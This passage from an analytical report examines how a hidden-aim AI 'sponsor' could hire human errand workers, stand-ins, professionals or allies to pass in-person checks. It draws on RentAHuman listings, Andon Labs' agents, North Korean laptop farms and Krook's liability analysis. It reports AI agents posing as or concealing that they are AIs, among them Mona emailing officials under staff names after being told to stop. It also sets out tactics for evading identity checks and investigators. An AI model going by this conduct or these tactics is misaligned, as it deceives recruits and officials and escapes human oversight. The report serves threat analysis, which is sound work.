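Toebbe saw the problem and went ahead. By the end of July 2021, he had received $30,000. In a letter left at his second drop site, he told the buyer that its payments so far fitted what an adversary would do to trap him. He reasoned that American security agencies might use $10,000 or $20,000 as bait, but would never hand over $100,000. In the same letter he offered the rest of his documents for about $5 million. Four weeks later he went to a third site, and that evening the FBI sent him another $70,000, bringing the total to the $100,000 he had originally asked for as proof that the buyer was genuine.

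## Hiring people to appear for an AI

The FBI had its own agents to watch Toebbe's drop site and an employee to meet Nozette in a hotel, posing as a Mossad officer. An AI sponsor has to find someone for every in-person appearance. How much that person needs to know depends on what the verifier wants to confirm, and someone who knows more can reveal more, charge more or refuse.

### Four kinds of intermediary

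An *errand worker* carries out a task for a stranger without knowing its purpose, like the courier who came to Ines's café. A *paid stand-in* knowingly poses as the sponsor, like the actor. A *professional*, such as a lawyer or a company-formation agent (a business that registers companies for clients), acts openly for someone else and has legal duties that the client cannot waive. A *committed ally* works for the sponsor for months or years, out of conviction, affection or self-interest, and recruits other people.

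| Intermediary | Presence | Match | Authorship | Backing | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errand worker | Yes | In their own name | Only that somebody sent them | The money or goods they carry | Where to go and what to do |
| Paid stand-in | Yes | In their own name, which may be the wrong one | A false claim | A false claim, plus the sponsor's money | The part, the history and what to promise |
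| Professional | Yes | In their own name, with a licence to look up | That a client instructs them | Their own liability, and sometimes money they hold | Who the client is and, usually, who controls it |
| Committed ally | Yes | In their own name | True of anything they write themselves | Their own money, decisions and legal responsibility | Enough about the aims to act without instructions |

The errand worker is the easiest to hire because he doesn't have to do anything dishonest, but, like the courier, he won't pass for the sponsor if anyone asks.

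The stand-in knows he is posing as someone else, but he doesn't have to know that he is doing it for an AI. He may think he is covering for a busy executive. If he and Ines compared notes after the meeting, they would learn that neither had ever met the sponsor, but not that the sponsor was an AI.

A professional can give Ines more assurance than a stranger in a café. If a lawyer tells her he acts for Marsh's foundation, she can look him up in the official list, ring his office, and complain to his regulator if he lied. He could also confirm that he holds money set aside for her pay. But he knows only what his client told him and what he checked.

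How much a lawyer or company-formation agent must check about a client depends on the country. The FATF recommends that lawyers identify their clients when they manage client money or help to buy property or set up companies, and that company-formation agents do so too. Britain applies such rules to both. US federal money-laundering rules impose no general duty on either to identify clients, although in 2023 the American Bar Association added to its model rules a duty for lawyers to look into the facts of each case they take on. Where a duty to identify the client applies, an AI sponsor needs a real person to name, as it would at a bank.

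Professionals do not always make the identity checks they should. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent emails under invented identities to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Some of these firms might have asked before completing a sale, and several countries have tightened their rules since. Still, an AI would approach such a firm much as the researchers did, by email and under an invented identity.

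The committed ally could satisfy Ines almost completely. Suppose Ruth believes in the sponsor's project, pays recruits from her own account and writes to them herself, with the AI advising her. If Ines asks to meet her patron, Ruth can come to the café, show her passport, recall the dropped drill and decide about the ladder on the spot. All her answers are true, but Ines still does not learn about the AI.

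Ruth may know that the sponsor is an AI, in which case it isn't posing as a human to her. Otherwise, she must believe in an invented human for months, with more chances than anyone else to notice that he never appears. Like Petra, she can also keep whatever is in her name and carry on without the AI. People do become attached to AI models. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days after users protested its removal. But complaining online takes much less commitment than meeting strangers on a model's behalf, and no public case shows an AI with a hidden aim gaining an ally like Ruth.

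### What listings on RentAHuman ask for

On 1 February 2026, the engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can directly hire people to run errands. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that an agent can search a directory of people by location and hourly rate and write to one of them, or post a task, called a bounty, and choose among the applicants. The platform holds the payment until the agent accepts proof that the worker did the job, usually a photo with a time or location attached.

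Some of the advertised jobs involve checks that require someone to appear in person. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports a request to collect a registered package from a post office, and heise online's *Rent a human* lists signing documents among the suggested tasks.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on what posters want. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 listings then publicly visible on the site. These listings offered places for 12,049 workers.

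Each listing carried an account code, assigned by the site's server, that showed how the poster had connected. People using a web browser posted 204 listings. Another 52 came through the site's programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The two software channels together supplied 99 listings, or 32.7% of the total.

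This doesn't prove that AIs wrote the 99 listings. People may have sent some of them with short scripts, and someone may approve each thing an agent posts. Mehta and Deshkumar treat 99 as a minimum for automated posting because programs can also post through a browser, but it isn't a minimum for posting by AIs.

One account published 20 listings under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests that at least some of the posting was automatic. Some listings gave 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself, as the place to send results. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that a program wrote the instructions for its own machine. A worker who followed them literally would have sent the result to his own computer, not to the poster.

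Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them. The site's field for the type of poster read "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. Two others read "other" and one read "founder". Workers' profiles can display a badge for verified identity, so the poster may know who the worker is, while the worker sees a name that the poster can change at will.

The researchers each read all 303 listings separately and marked those that raised a security concern. Their agreement was well beyond chance (kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their differences by discussion and sorted the cases into six classes.

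| Class in Mehta and Deshkumar | Listings | Median pay | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create new email accounts, with up to 100 places |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as another software engineer in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Ring a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places |
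| One-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Help with the codes used to log in |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a crypto exchange and pass its identity check |

The four identity-proxy listings come closest in the data to hiring a stand-in. The most explicit one sought a native English speaker to represent somebody else's professional profile in every interview and in daily team communications, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". It offered $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours, or $1,800. A related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications, which suggests that people will apply for openly deceptive work at that rate, though applying takes very little effort. North Korean IT workers have sought similar help. But the explicit listing was posted through the website, and the worker was to impersonate a job applicant, not an employer, so it isn't evidence that an AI hired someone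 to play a sponsor.

The referral listings, all from software channels, are more relevant to the bank checks. They offered people $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to register with an exchange and complete its identity check, presumably as themselves. If anyone accepted, the exchange correctly identified a person whom a stranger had paid to register.

Few tasks needed a person in a particular place. Mehta and Deshkumar report that workers could do 91.7% of the tasks remotely and that 14 required presence. Their percentage implies about 25, so one of the figures is wrong, but both are small. In one task, a software account called "Clawdia" asked somebody to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The researchers coded this as a security concern because it turned a software request into a delivery to a named place at a set time. Others may see it as a practical joke,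 and the library calls also look harmless individually. The researchers' classes therefore reflect what the site makes possible as well as what anyone intended.

### Completed jobs with no recorded worker

A listing doesn't show that a worker went anywhere in person. Of the 303 listings, 168 were open, 50 cancelled, 39 assigned, 37 completed and 9 partly filled, and posters had filled less than 1% of the places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar also write that 295 listings were wholly or partly filled, but their table contradicts this. For 35 of the 37 completed listings, the site recorded no worker.

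The researchers suspect that posters get the work done during the application stage and then close the listing without paying. To try the process, one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid, but this was only one attempt at one low-paid task. Posters might also mark a listing completed because they no longer needed the work or had hired somebody privately, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

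If the suspicion is right, even an AI sponsor that wants to hire honestly will have to pay people before it knows whether they will turn up, because workers who have done one task without pay will want to be paid in advance.

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts, to pay or talk outside the platform, or to keep an impersonation quiet. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless. They wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 listings, so the rules' accuracy on new listings is unknown. The counts in the six classes add up to only 35, so at least 16 of the 51 abusive listings have no class. The rule for confidentiality and impersonation flagged only two listings, although there were four identity-proxy listings.

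Screening that checks for suspicious wording would not flag a request to take a letter to a woman in a café, even if the sender is an AI posing as the head of a foundation.

### Reporters, and a laundromat

Journalists who offered themselves for hire found even less activity than the data suggest. Becher reports that Reece Rogers of *Wired* heard nothing from agents even after he cut his rate to $5 an hour. When he did get responses, he found that human founders were closely directing the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their AI start-ups. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes two days of work that earned nothing. *Wired* and Ars Technica share an owner and often share articles, so this may be the same test. Becher also reports that Business Insider found many low-effort online tasks and listings that looked like crypto scams.

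The site's own numbers are hard to interpret. In March it had about 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active tasks, and Tani said that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. But in February the homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of worker places in the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded. The 11,300 active tasks may also be worker places, in which case there were far fewer separate tasks. RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but people may sign up out of curiosity or hope, so this count doesn't show how many would go to a café.

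The company gives a more ambitious account of itself in *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It reports using the marketplace for "live deployments", including an AI-managed laundromat, to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. The profile doesn't give the laundromat's location, the number of workers or any results.

The reporters' experience and the company's claim can both be true, because a marketplace may have little ordinary demand while its owners run their own trials on it. Neither shows an agent choosing on its own to hide behind a human. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer who connected it, so most agents there have a human who could attend a meeting for them.

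### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, describes asking its office agent, Bengt, to get a gym assembled. Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera, paid him and left a good review. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. When Andon Labs rang the worker, Vadim, afterwards, he said he had guessed that the caller was an AI because it "sounded like a bot". He thought it was funny and had no complaints.

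Vadim learned that he was working for an AI without asking for an in-person check, and it made no difference to him. If recruits don't mind working for an AI, it doesn't need to send someone to pose as the human sponsor. But Vadim's job was innocent and well paid, and Ines, who works on rooftops, has more reason to care whether her sponsor is human.

Andon Labs next gave an agent called Luna, which ran on an Anthropic model, up to $100,000 and a company card to set up and run a shop. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna advertised on a jobs site and hired two people after interviews, without telling them at the outset that their boss would be an AI. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the hiring process. Luna replied that he would not, and he took the job. Andon Labs acknowledged, according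 to Good Morning America, that Luna disclosed what it was "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it". An AI like this could not pose as a human sponsor for long, because it would admit to being an AI when asked. GPT-4, by contrast, lied when the worker in the CAPTCHA case asked it the same question.

In a second trial, an agent called Mona was in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona advertised for baristas on two sites and interviewed them by phone (Euronews, 2026). Current agents therefore seem able to hire people to turn up at a fixed place every day, as long as the job is real.

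But the hiring depended on humans. The founders signed the shop's three-year lease and helped with its permits. Andon Labs employs and pays the staff of both businesses, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of zero human "decision-makers", not of zero humans. Johnson could look up his employer and sue it. An AI sponsor with no such company behind it would have to recruit people without a real contract, a registered employer or anyone to sign the lease, and Andon's trials don't test whether it could.

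People provided the accounts in other trials too. Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026) describes an agent that opened its own email and LinkedIn accounts but paid with a virtual card that its owner, Botero, had set up with a limited budget. The agent said on LinkedIn that it was an AI.

### Agents that use the name of somebody nearby

Agents have also used the identities of real people without hiring them. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again in another colleague's name. Human Resources Director reports that when Fry told her agent Cass to report a pothole, it complained to the council, then also wrote to her member of Parliament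 and signed the letter with her real name.

Unlike Lena Brandt's name, a borrowed name leads anyone who searches for it to a real person, and often to a phone number. If the licensing office had phoned the employee about the application, the deception would probably have come out quickly, and the agent could not have answered in her place. The café's employee would have known about the business, which may be why officials had no reason to be suspicious.

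A name is not enough for an office that requires proof of identity. Mona got a permit for outdoor seating through the Swedish police's online service, but that service did not require BankID, according to Andon Labs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most Swedes use BankID, an electronic identity, to log in to banks and public offices. Mona has no BankID, so it would need a human to log in to any service that requires one.

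An earlier vending agent at Anthropic, Claudius, went further and said it was a human in a blue blazer, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) mentions. According to Anthropic, it offered to deliver goods to customers in person, and staff had to point out that it couldn't. Those customers worked in the building and knew it was an AI. A recruit who received the same promise from a patron he believed was human would have waited for him and become suspicious when nobody came.

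### The sponsor has to take somebody's word for it

Suppose the AI behind Daniel Marsh has hired the actor, who is on his way to meet Ines. The AI has to find out whether he arrived, what he said and whether she believed him. It can't observe the meeting in person, so it must check on its stand-in remotely, using his phone, his camera and his account of the afternoon.

The AI has to check on the actor remotely, so the weaknesses of remote checks that have helped AIs impersonate people now work against it. The "proof of presence" on RentAHuman is a photo from a device that the worker controls. A photo of a café with a time and place attached shows at most that somebody's phone was there. It doesn't show whether the actor talked to Ines or told her everything. He can also make a convincing photo with an image generator. An open phone line would reveal more, but he can mute it, blame the reception,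 or write Ines a note.

Bengt could watch Vadim because it had a camera on premises that belonged to the company running it. Ines chose the café, so the sponsor has no equipment there. NIST draws a similar distinction between a kiosk and an applicant's own laptop.

Mona's mistakes show that an agent may know little about a place even when people work for it there every day. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. For the seating permit, it sketched a street it had never seen, and the police returned the sketch for revision. The baristas corrected Mona because they wanted the café to work. A stand-in who is keeping up a lie, or who would rather be somewhere else, has less reason to volunteer the truth.

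Economists call this a problem of hidden action, and a small calculation shows what it costs. Let *w* be the actor's fee, *c* what it costs him in time and nerves to attend, and *p* the probability that the sponsor finds out and withholds the fee if he stays at home. If he goes, he gains *w* − *c*. If he stays at home and claims to have gone, he can expect (1 − *p*)*w*. Going pays better only if

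*pw* > *c*, or *w* > *c*/*p*.

If attending costs the stand-in $50 and the sponsor would catch him skipping it nine times out of ten, any fee above about $56 is enough to make attending worthwhile. If the sponsor would catch him only one time in four, the fee has to exceed $200. Most people do what they agreed to do without calculating like this, and the prospect of more work or a good review also keeps them honest. But a fee paid on completion doesn't protect against theft when the stand-in is carrying something worth more to him than the fee and all later work together.

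How likely the sponsor is to find out what happened depends on the check. If the AI sends someone to register a company, it can look for the company in a public register. It can also track a parcel or test a new bank account with a payment, so it doesn't have to trust its intermediary about any of these results. But the result of a meeting is what Ines now thinks, and the sponsor's only independent evidence of that is her next message. A recruit who has stopped believing the sponsor may write exactly as she did before, particularly if she has gone to the police, as the Maryland woman did before officers lured the second courier back.

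The sponsor could send another person to observe the meeting. This would give it two reports to compare, but a second person it has never checked would also have seen both participants' faces. A trusted ally such as Ruth would be a better observer. But the sponsor must have come to trust Ruth over a network, so no in-person check supports that trust, just as none supports the first signature in a chain of powers of attorney. She might be an undercover officer, as Toebbe's buyer was, or a journalist.

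Even an agent with good information may not act on it. At Luna's shop, a worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before losing the job. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own written policy and needed a reminder. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna warned the worker repeatedly and then recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Later models may keep better track of their staff, but that would help more with lateness, which leaves a record, than with what an actor says at a café meeting.

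A human patron who suspects his stand-in can visit unannounced and question him. An AI can't visit, but it can stop paying the stand-in, post a bad review or threaten to expose him, though exposing him would also expose the arrangement. It could hire somebody to go to his door, but that person too would report back by phone.

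## Who is exposed when someone else appears

The sponsor can't appear in person, so an actor goes to the café in place of Daniel Marsh and takes a risk by doing so. Ines has seen his face, a camera above the till may have recorded it, and the messages hiring him are on his phone. If the sensors turn out to be part of a crime, the police will probably look for him long before they try to find out who wrote to him.

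### Three kinds of exposure

A recruit's exposure is the chance that she will suffer for trusting the wrong sponsor. Ines could lose her pay, or come under suspicion for work whose purpose nobody told her. She has also given the sponsor her name, address and bank details without getting comparable details in return.

By appearing in person, an intermediary risks being identified and held responsible for what the appearance made possible, whether or not he understood what that was.

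The sponsor's exposure is the chance that somebody discovers it is an AI or cuts it off from the accounts, money and people it uses.

One decision can affect these differently. When the freelancer rents a storage unit in his own name, the sponsor's exposure hardly changes, but he becomes the tenant responsible for whatever arrives there. When the actor visits Ines, he becomes identifiable and the sponsor has one more possible witness against it, but Ines may carry on with work she would otherwise have given up.

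People often have two of these roles at once. The freelancer is a recruit when he accepts a job and an intermediary when he signs at the company registry, so he faces both kinds of risk.

### What each check leaves behind

| Check | What remains afterwards | Who holds it | Whom it identifies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting | Memories, the messages beforehand, perhaps camera footage | The recruit, the visitor and the café | The visitor's face, and his name only if the recruit saw a document |
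| Notary | The certificate, often a journal entry, and a recording if the signer appeared by video | The notary and whoever received the document | The person who signed |
| Bank branch | Identity details, the ownership form, camera footage and later payments | The bank | The account holder, and anyone he named as an owner |
| Handover | A delivery record, perhaps doorbell footage, and the goods | The carrier, the marketplace or the recruit | The courier, and the account that paid him |

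In every row, the record mainly identifies the person who came, which is what a clerk or notary wants to know. An investigator who starts from the notary's journal will find Petra, who signed the power of attorney, and one who starts from the bank will find the freelancer. Evidence of the sponsor is usually in other records, such as the payment to the courier, the messages that arranged the visit, or a name that an honest recruit wrote on a form.

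The records also last for different lengths of time. A US bank has to keep a customer's identity details for five years after the account closes, and an Alabama notary has to keep the recording of a video signing for seven years. A café may overwrite its footage within weeks. Meeting in a café, the check a recruit can most easily make herself, therefore leaves the weakest record unless she writes down what happened and keeps the messages.

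### Americans who appeared for North Korean workers

The closest human parallel to an AI sponsor is a fraud whose organisers are in the wrong country to appear in person. North Korea places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false or stolen names, and its government receives an estimated 85–90% of their earnings. The employers believe they are hiring someone in the United States, so somebody there has to receive the company laptop, keep it running and let the worker connect to it from abroad. Investigators call a home that hosts these laptops a *laptop farm*.

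Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike as saying that the farms solve problems that are "physical, financial, and legal". Without people in the United States, the workers could not receive the employer's equipment, get past location controls, or satisfy identity checks. An AI seeking those jobs would need the same help.

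Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay gave more help than most facilitators. Travis was an active-duty soldier in Georgia, and the other two lived in California. According to the Justice Department, from about September 2019 to November 2022 they lent their identities to workers they knew were outside the United States and hosted the laptops that employers sent. The department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* adds that the workers wrote CVs in the men's names with invented experience. The men let the workers use their identities to get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and to open the bank accounts that received the salaries. Travis and Salazar went to drug tests themselves.

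The drug tests established presence and match, because a real person attended and he was who he said he was. But he was not the man who would do the work, and the employer had no reason to suspect this. Ines has the same problem with authorship when an actor comes to her café, except that the stand-in at the drug test had the right passport.

The three men received about $59,000 of the roughly $1.28 million in salaries, less than 5%. CyberScoop reports the sentences of the two who avoided prison.

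| | Received at least | Ordered to forfeit | Other punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 | 12 months in prison, then three years of supervised release |
| Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | Three years of probation and a $2,000 fine |
| Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | Three years of probation and a $2,000 fine |

The forfeiture orders add up to about $1.285 million, almost exactly what the employers paid in salaries. Most likely, the court held each man responsible for what the workers earned in his name. Phagnasay has to give up nearly 200 times what he is known to have received. The overseas workers kept most of the money, but the accounts and employment records were in the names of the three Americans.

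Larger operators kept a bigger share and went to prison for longer. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey, with at least four other Americans, used the identities of more than 80 people to help overseas workers get jobs at more than 100 companies. The six received at least $696,000 of the scheme's $5 million or more in revenue, according to the Justice Department. They hosted laptops and set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts so that the workers appeared to belong to American firms. The courts sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months and Zhenxing Wang to 92, according to a later department release.

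Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years, according to The Record's *Multiple US citizens plead guilty to helping North Korean IT workers earn*. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme that generated* puts the fraud at $17 million. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland received 15 months for helping workers in China get jobs at more than a dozen companies, the Justice Department reports. Matthew Knoot of Nashville received 18 months. His sentence and that of another helper, Erick Prince, were the seventh and eighth for American laptop farmers in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

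### How the farms came to light

Some workers' computers exposed them. Tom's Hardware's *FBI shuts down over 40 North Korean laptop farms used by fake* mentions a case at Amazon, where IT staff noticed that a worker's keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to arrive, too long for someone typing in the same country. Security companies look for such patterns across many clients. CrowdStrike worked with the FBI to find the network that the bureau broke up in September 2026. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that CrowdStrike identified an average of two new cases a day that month. Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter-adversary operations, thinks this is only a small part of the total.

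The official announcements don't explain what first led investigators to Travis and the other two. No drug test, fingerprint check or interview exposed the arrangement in any case with a published explanation. Technical monitoring of the worker's connection was more effective, because the connection led to the person the employer had never met.

In the September operation, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. They made no arrests there because the authorities wanted to shut the farms down quickly rather than wait for prosecutors to prepare charges. The agents warned the hosts that they could face criminal penalties if they kept helping. The FBI says that the North Koreans use both witting and unwitting helpers, so for some hosts the search may have been the first clear sign that they had a problem.

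The Justice Department (2026) says that prosecutors in Ohio have charged 14 people in a scheme that affected more than 70 companies. The charges were announced on 13 October 2026. Two Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo, have been arrested but have not yet been tried. Vicens, in *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown*, reports that ten of the others are based in China. According to the indictment, the China-based operators directed Pena and other Americans, one of whom recruited, managed and trained Bostelle. Two defendants' identities remain sealed.

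The people directing these schemes have mostly avoided arrest. Prosecutors charged eight Chinese and Taiwanese nationals in the Boston case against the Wangs, four North Koreans in Atlanta, and the ten people in China in the Ohio indictment. When they announced the charges, they reported no arrests among these 22, while the four Americans in the same cases were all under arrest or had agreed to plead guilty. The four North Koreans had allegedly travelled to the United Arab Emirates and worked there as a team.

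Travel can expose an organiser to arrest. Polish police arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities to overseas workers, in May 2024, and Poland extradited him that December. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income for North* reports that he was sentenced to 60 months. Even an organiser who stays at home has neighbours and colleagues who could identify him, so the US government also offers rewards of up to $5 million for help disrupting North Korea's illicit finances.

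An AI sponsor differs from human organisers in a way that matters to intermediaries, who can meet human organisers in person. Kejia Wang travelled to the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dandong, including in 2023, and met the people he was working with. A helper who insists on such a visit can find out that the organisers exist. An AI could also send a stand-in to meet him, but that would add another person who had to convince someone who knew how the business worked.

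### Recruits who never meet their handler

Russian services have shown how much a sponsor can get done without anyone meeting the recruit in person. In March 2024, a fire damaged an east London warehouse that belonged to a Ukrainian-linked business. Dylan Earl, a young man from Leicestershire, had arranged the attack for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation he had contacted through Telegram. He did not go to the warehouse, and he had never met some of the people who set the fire. In October 2025, a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison and his main accomplice, Jake Reeves, to 12. Three other men involved in the attack also went to prison, but nobody stood trial for sending Earl the Telegram messages.

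German police call people like these "disposable agents". Poland's government said in October 2025 that its services had detained 55 people suspected of working for Russian intelligence. Ukraine's security service said that year that it had arrested more than 700 people since the spring of 2024 for sabotage, arson and bomb plots, about a quarter of them under 18. These totals include people who spied or who met a handler in person, so they overstate the number hired entirely online. They cover people caught inside each country and give little information about handlers, who can stay in Russia and write under a screen name.

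Investigators sometimes learn who was behind an attack, though identifying an organisation is easier than arresting the officer who gave the orders. After parcels caught fire in courier depots in Germany, Poland and Britain in July 2024, Lithuanian prosecutors announced 15 suspects and attributed the plot to people linked to Russian military intelligence.

Unlike Earl, who knew roughly whom he was working for, some Ukrainian recruits were deceived by Russian handlers who posed as officers of Ukraine's security service and told them that the task was a secret operation against Russia. These recruits were in Ines's position, with far more at stake, and could have discovered the deception by asking at a police station. To a recruit who receives tasks by message, a human handler may look much the same as an AI would, which suggests that an AI would not have to send a stand-in to everyone it hired.

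### From the stand-in to the sponsor

An investigator who has found the actor from Ines's café starts with what the actor has kept. His phone may contain the sponsor's messages and their times, the name the sponsor used, and the account that paid him. If the sponsor hired him through a marketplace, the platform has a record of which account posted the job and how it connected, as the RentAHuman data showed. Each of these records leads to another company, which the investigator can ask for its own records.

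Investigators traced the Wang scheme partly through its money. Employers paid salaries into accounts that the Wangs had opened, and much of the money then went to people overseas. In October 2024, agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. By June 2025, prosecutors had charged eight foreign nationals, and the government had seized 29 financial accounts. If an AI sponsor paid its recruits, investigators would instead need to find out where the sponsor got the money.

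A cooperating intermediary can give investigators a live conversation with the sponsor, which they can't get from records. Police have used such conversations against couriers, who had to come to a place and time the victim could choose. An AI won't come to a trap, but it may answer a message, accept a file or make another payment, and each of these creates a new record. If the sponsor stops writing, it has at least lost an intermediary.

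Two intermediaries can learn a good deal by comparing what they know, without help from the police. Ines may have heard that Marsh was based in Rotterdam, while the actor thought he was covering for a man in Boston. They may find that both were paid from the same wallet. The chance that two intermediaries will talk grows quickly with the size of the operation, because *n* intermediaries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people and 190 for twenty. Most pairs will never meet, and a careful sponsor will keep them apart, but it can't do so when it sends one intermediary to reassure another.

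Comparing notes can also reveal a purpose that isn't apparent from any single task. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that a contractor who photographs a building and a courier who collects a package from storage raise no alarm, and that a freelancer who registers a company passes background checks because the work is lawful. Someone who has spoken to all three people could see that the jobs are connected, while a bank or marketplace sees only one of them.

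### When no human stands at the top

In the North Korean and Russian cases, investigators are looking for people. If they instead traced the actor's messages to an AI agent, they might find that somebody had set it running and paid for it. That person may have intended the crime, intended something harmless, or forgotten about the agent. If the agent stole its account or runs on a machine that nobody is watching, there may be no such person to find.

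Prosecutors often offer an intermediary leniency in return for help against whoever directed him. An actor who appeared in person for an AI would have no human superior to help them prosecute, which would weaken his position. He could still help find and stop the agent, and his messages might show that it had deceived him. But if a court wanted to hold someone responsible for the harm, he would be the available defendant.

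Finding an AI could be more useful than identifying a human organiser, though. The ten defendants in China can recruit new helpers for as long as they stay free. An AI stops when the people who control its computers shut it down, as AISI did when its traffic alert exposed the agent that had invented Lena Brandt. This requires no extradition, but it may not work if the computers are in a country that won't help or the agent has copied itself elsewhere. If the company that runs the model has kept the agent's messages, investigators may also get a fuller account of its plans than they would get from a human organiser.

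In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Joshua Krook (2026), a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, examines who would be criminally liable if an AI agent organised a crime through hired people. Krook starts from the English doctrine of *innocent agency*. If a person gets an unknowing helper to carry out a crime, the law treats that person as the one who committed it. In an old case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. She was innocent because she did not know about the poison, and the court convicted Saunders of murder.

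The doctrine works when the one who knows the plan is human. An AI that divides a crime into lawful errands can put its recruits in the wife's position, but the law doesn't treat the AI as a person who can have a guilty mind, so nobody is in Saunders's position unless a user intended the crime.

Krook examines five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired person (whom he calls a "tasker") would be liable.

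| Krook's scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent commits a crime in pursuit of a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
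| Several agents work together | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts 20 combinations and concludes that one leads to clear liability, ten lead to liability only under some condition, such as knowledge or negligence, and nine lead to none. His totals fit the table if the two developers rated "unlikely" count as conditional and the one rated "very unlikely" counts as not liable.

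The nine cases without liability look more alarming than they should, because five of them concern the AI agent's own liability, and it cannot be liable in any scenario. Among the humans and companies, liability is clear in one case, conditional in ten and absent in four. These counts also give each scenario equal weight, although nobody knows how often each would occur. When a user asks for the crime, existing law has an obvious defendant.

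The column for hired people matters most here because it is the same in every row. The recruit's liability depends on what he knew, whether or not anyone else is liable. English courts require an accessory to know the essential facts that make the act a crime, and they may treat someone who deliberately avoided finding out as if he knew. The courier in Ines's café believed he was delivering a letter, so he would not be liable as an accessory under this test. The actor knew he was lying about who he was, but he may not have known what the sensors were for. His lie might be an offence in itself, and it would make it harder to believe that he didn't know.

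Krook's account of the law is unreliable on two points. He relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* for the liability of a user whose agent goes further than planned. Under that 1985 decision, someone could be guilty of an accomplice's further crime if they had foreseen that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so convicting such a user would be harder than Krook suggests. He also writes that people who assist generally escape liability if the crime never happens, but since 2008 English law has had separate offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, which apply even if nobody commits it.

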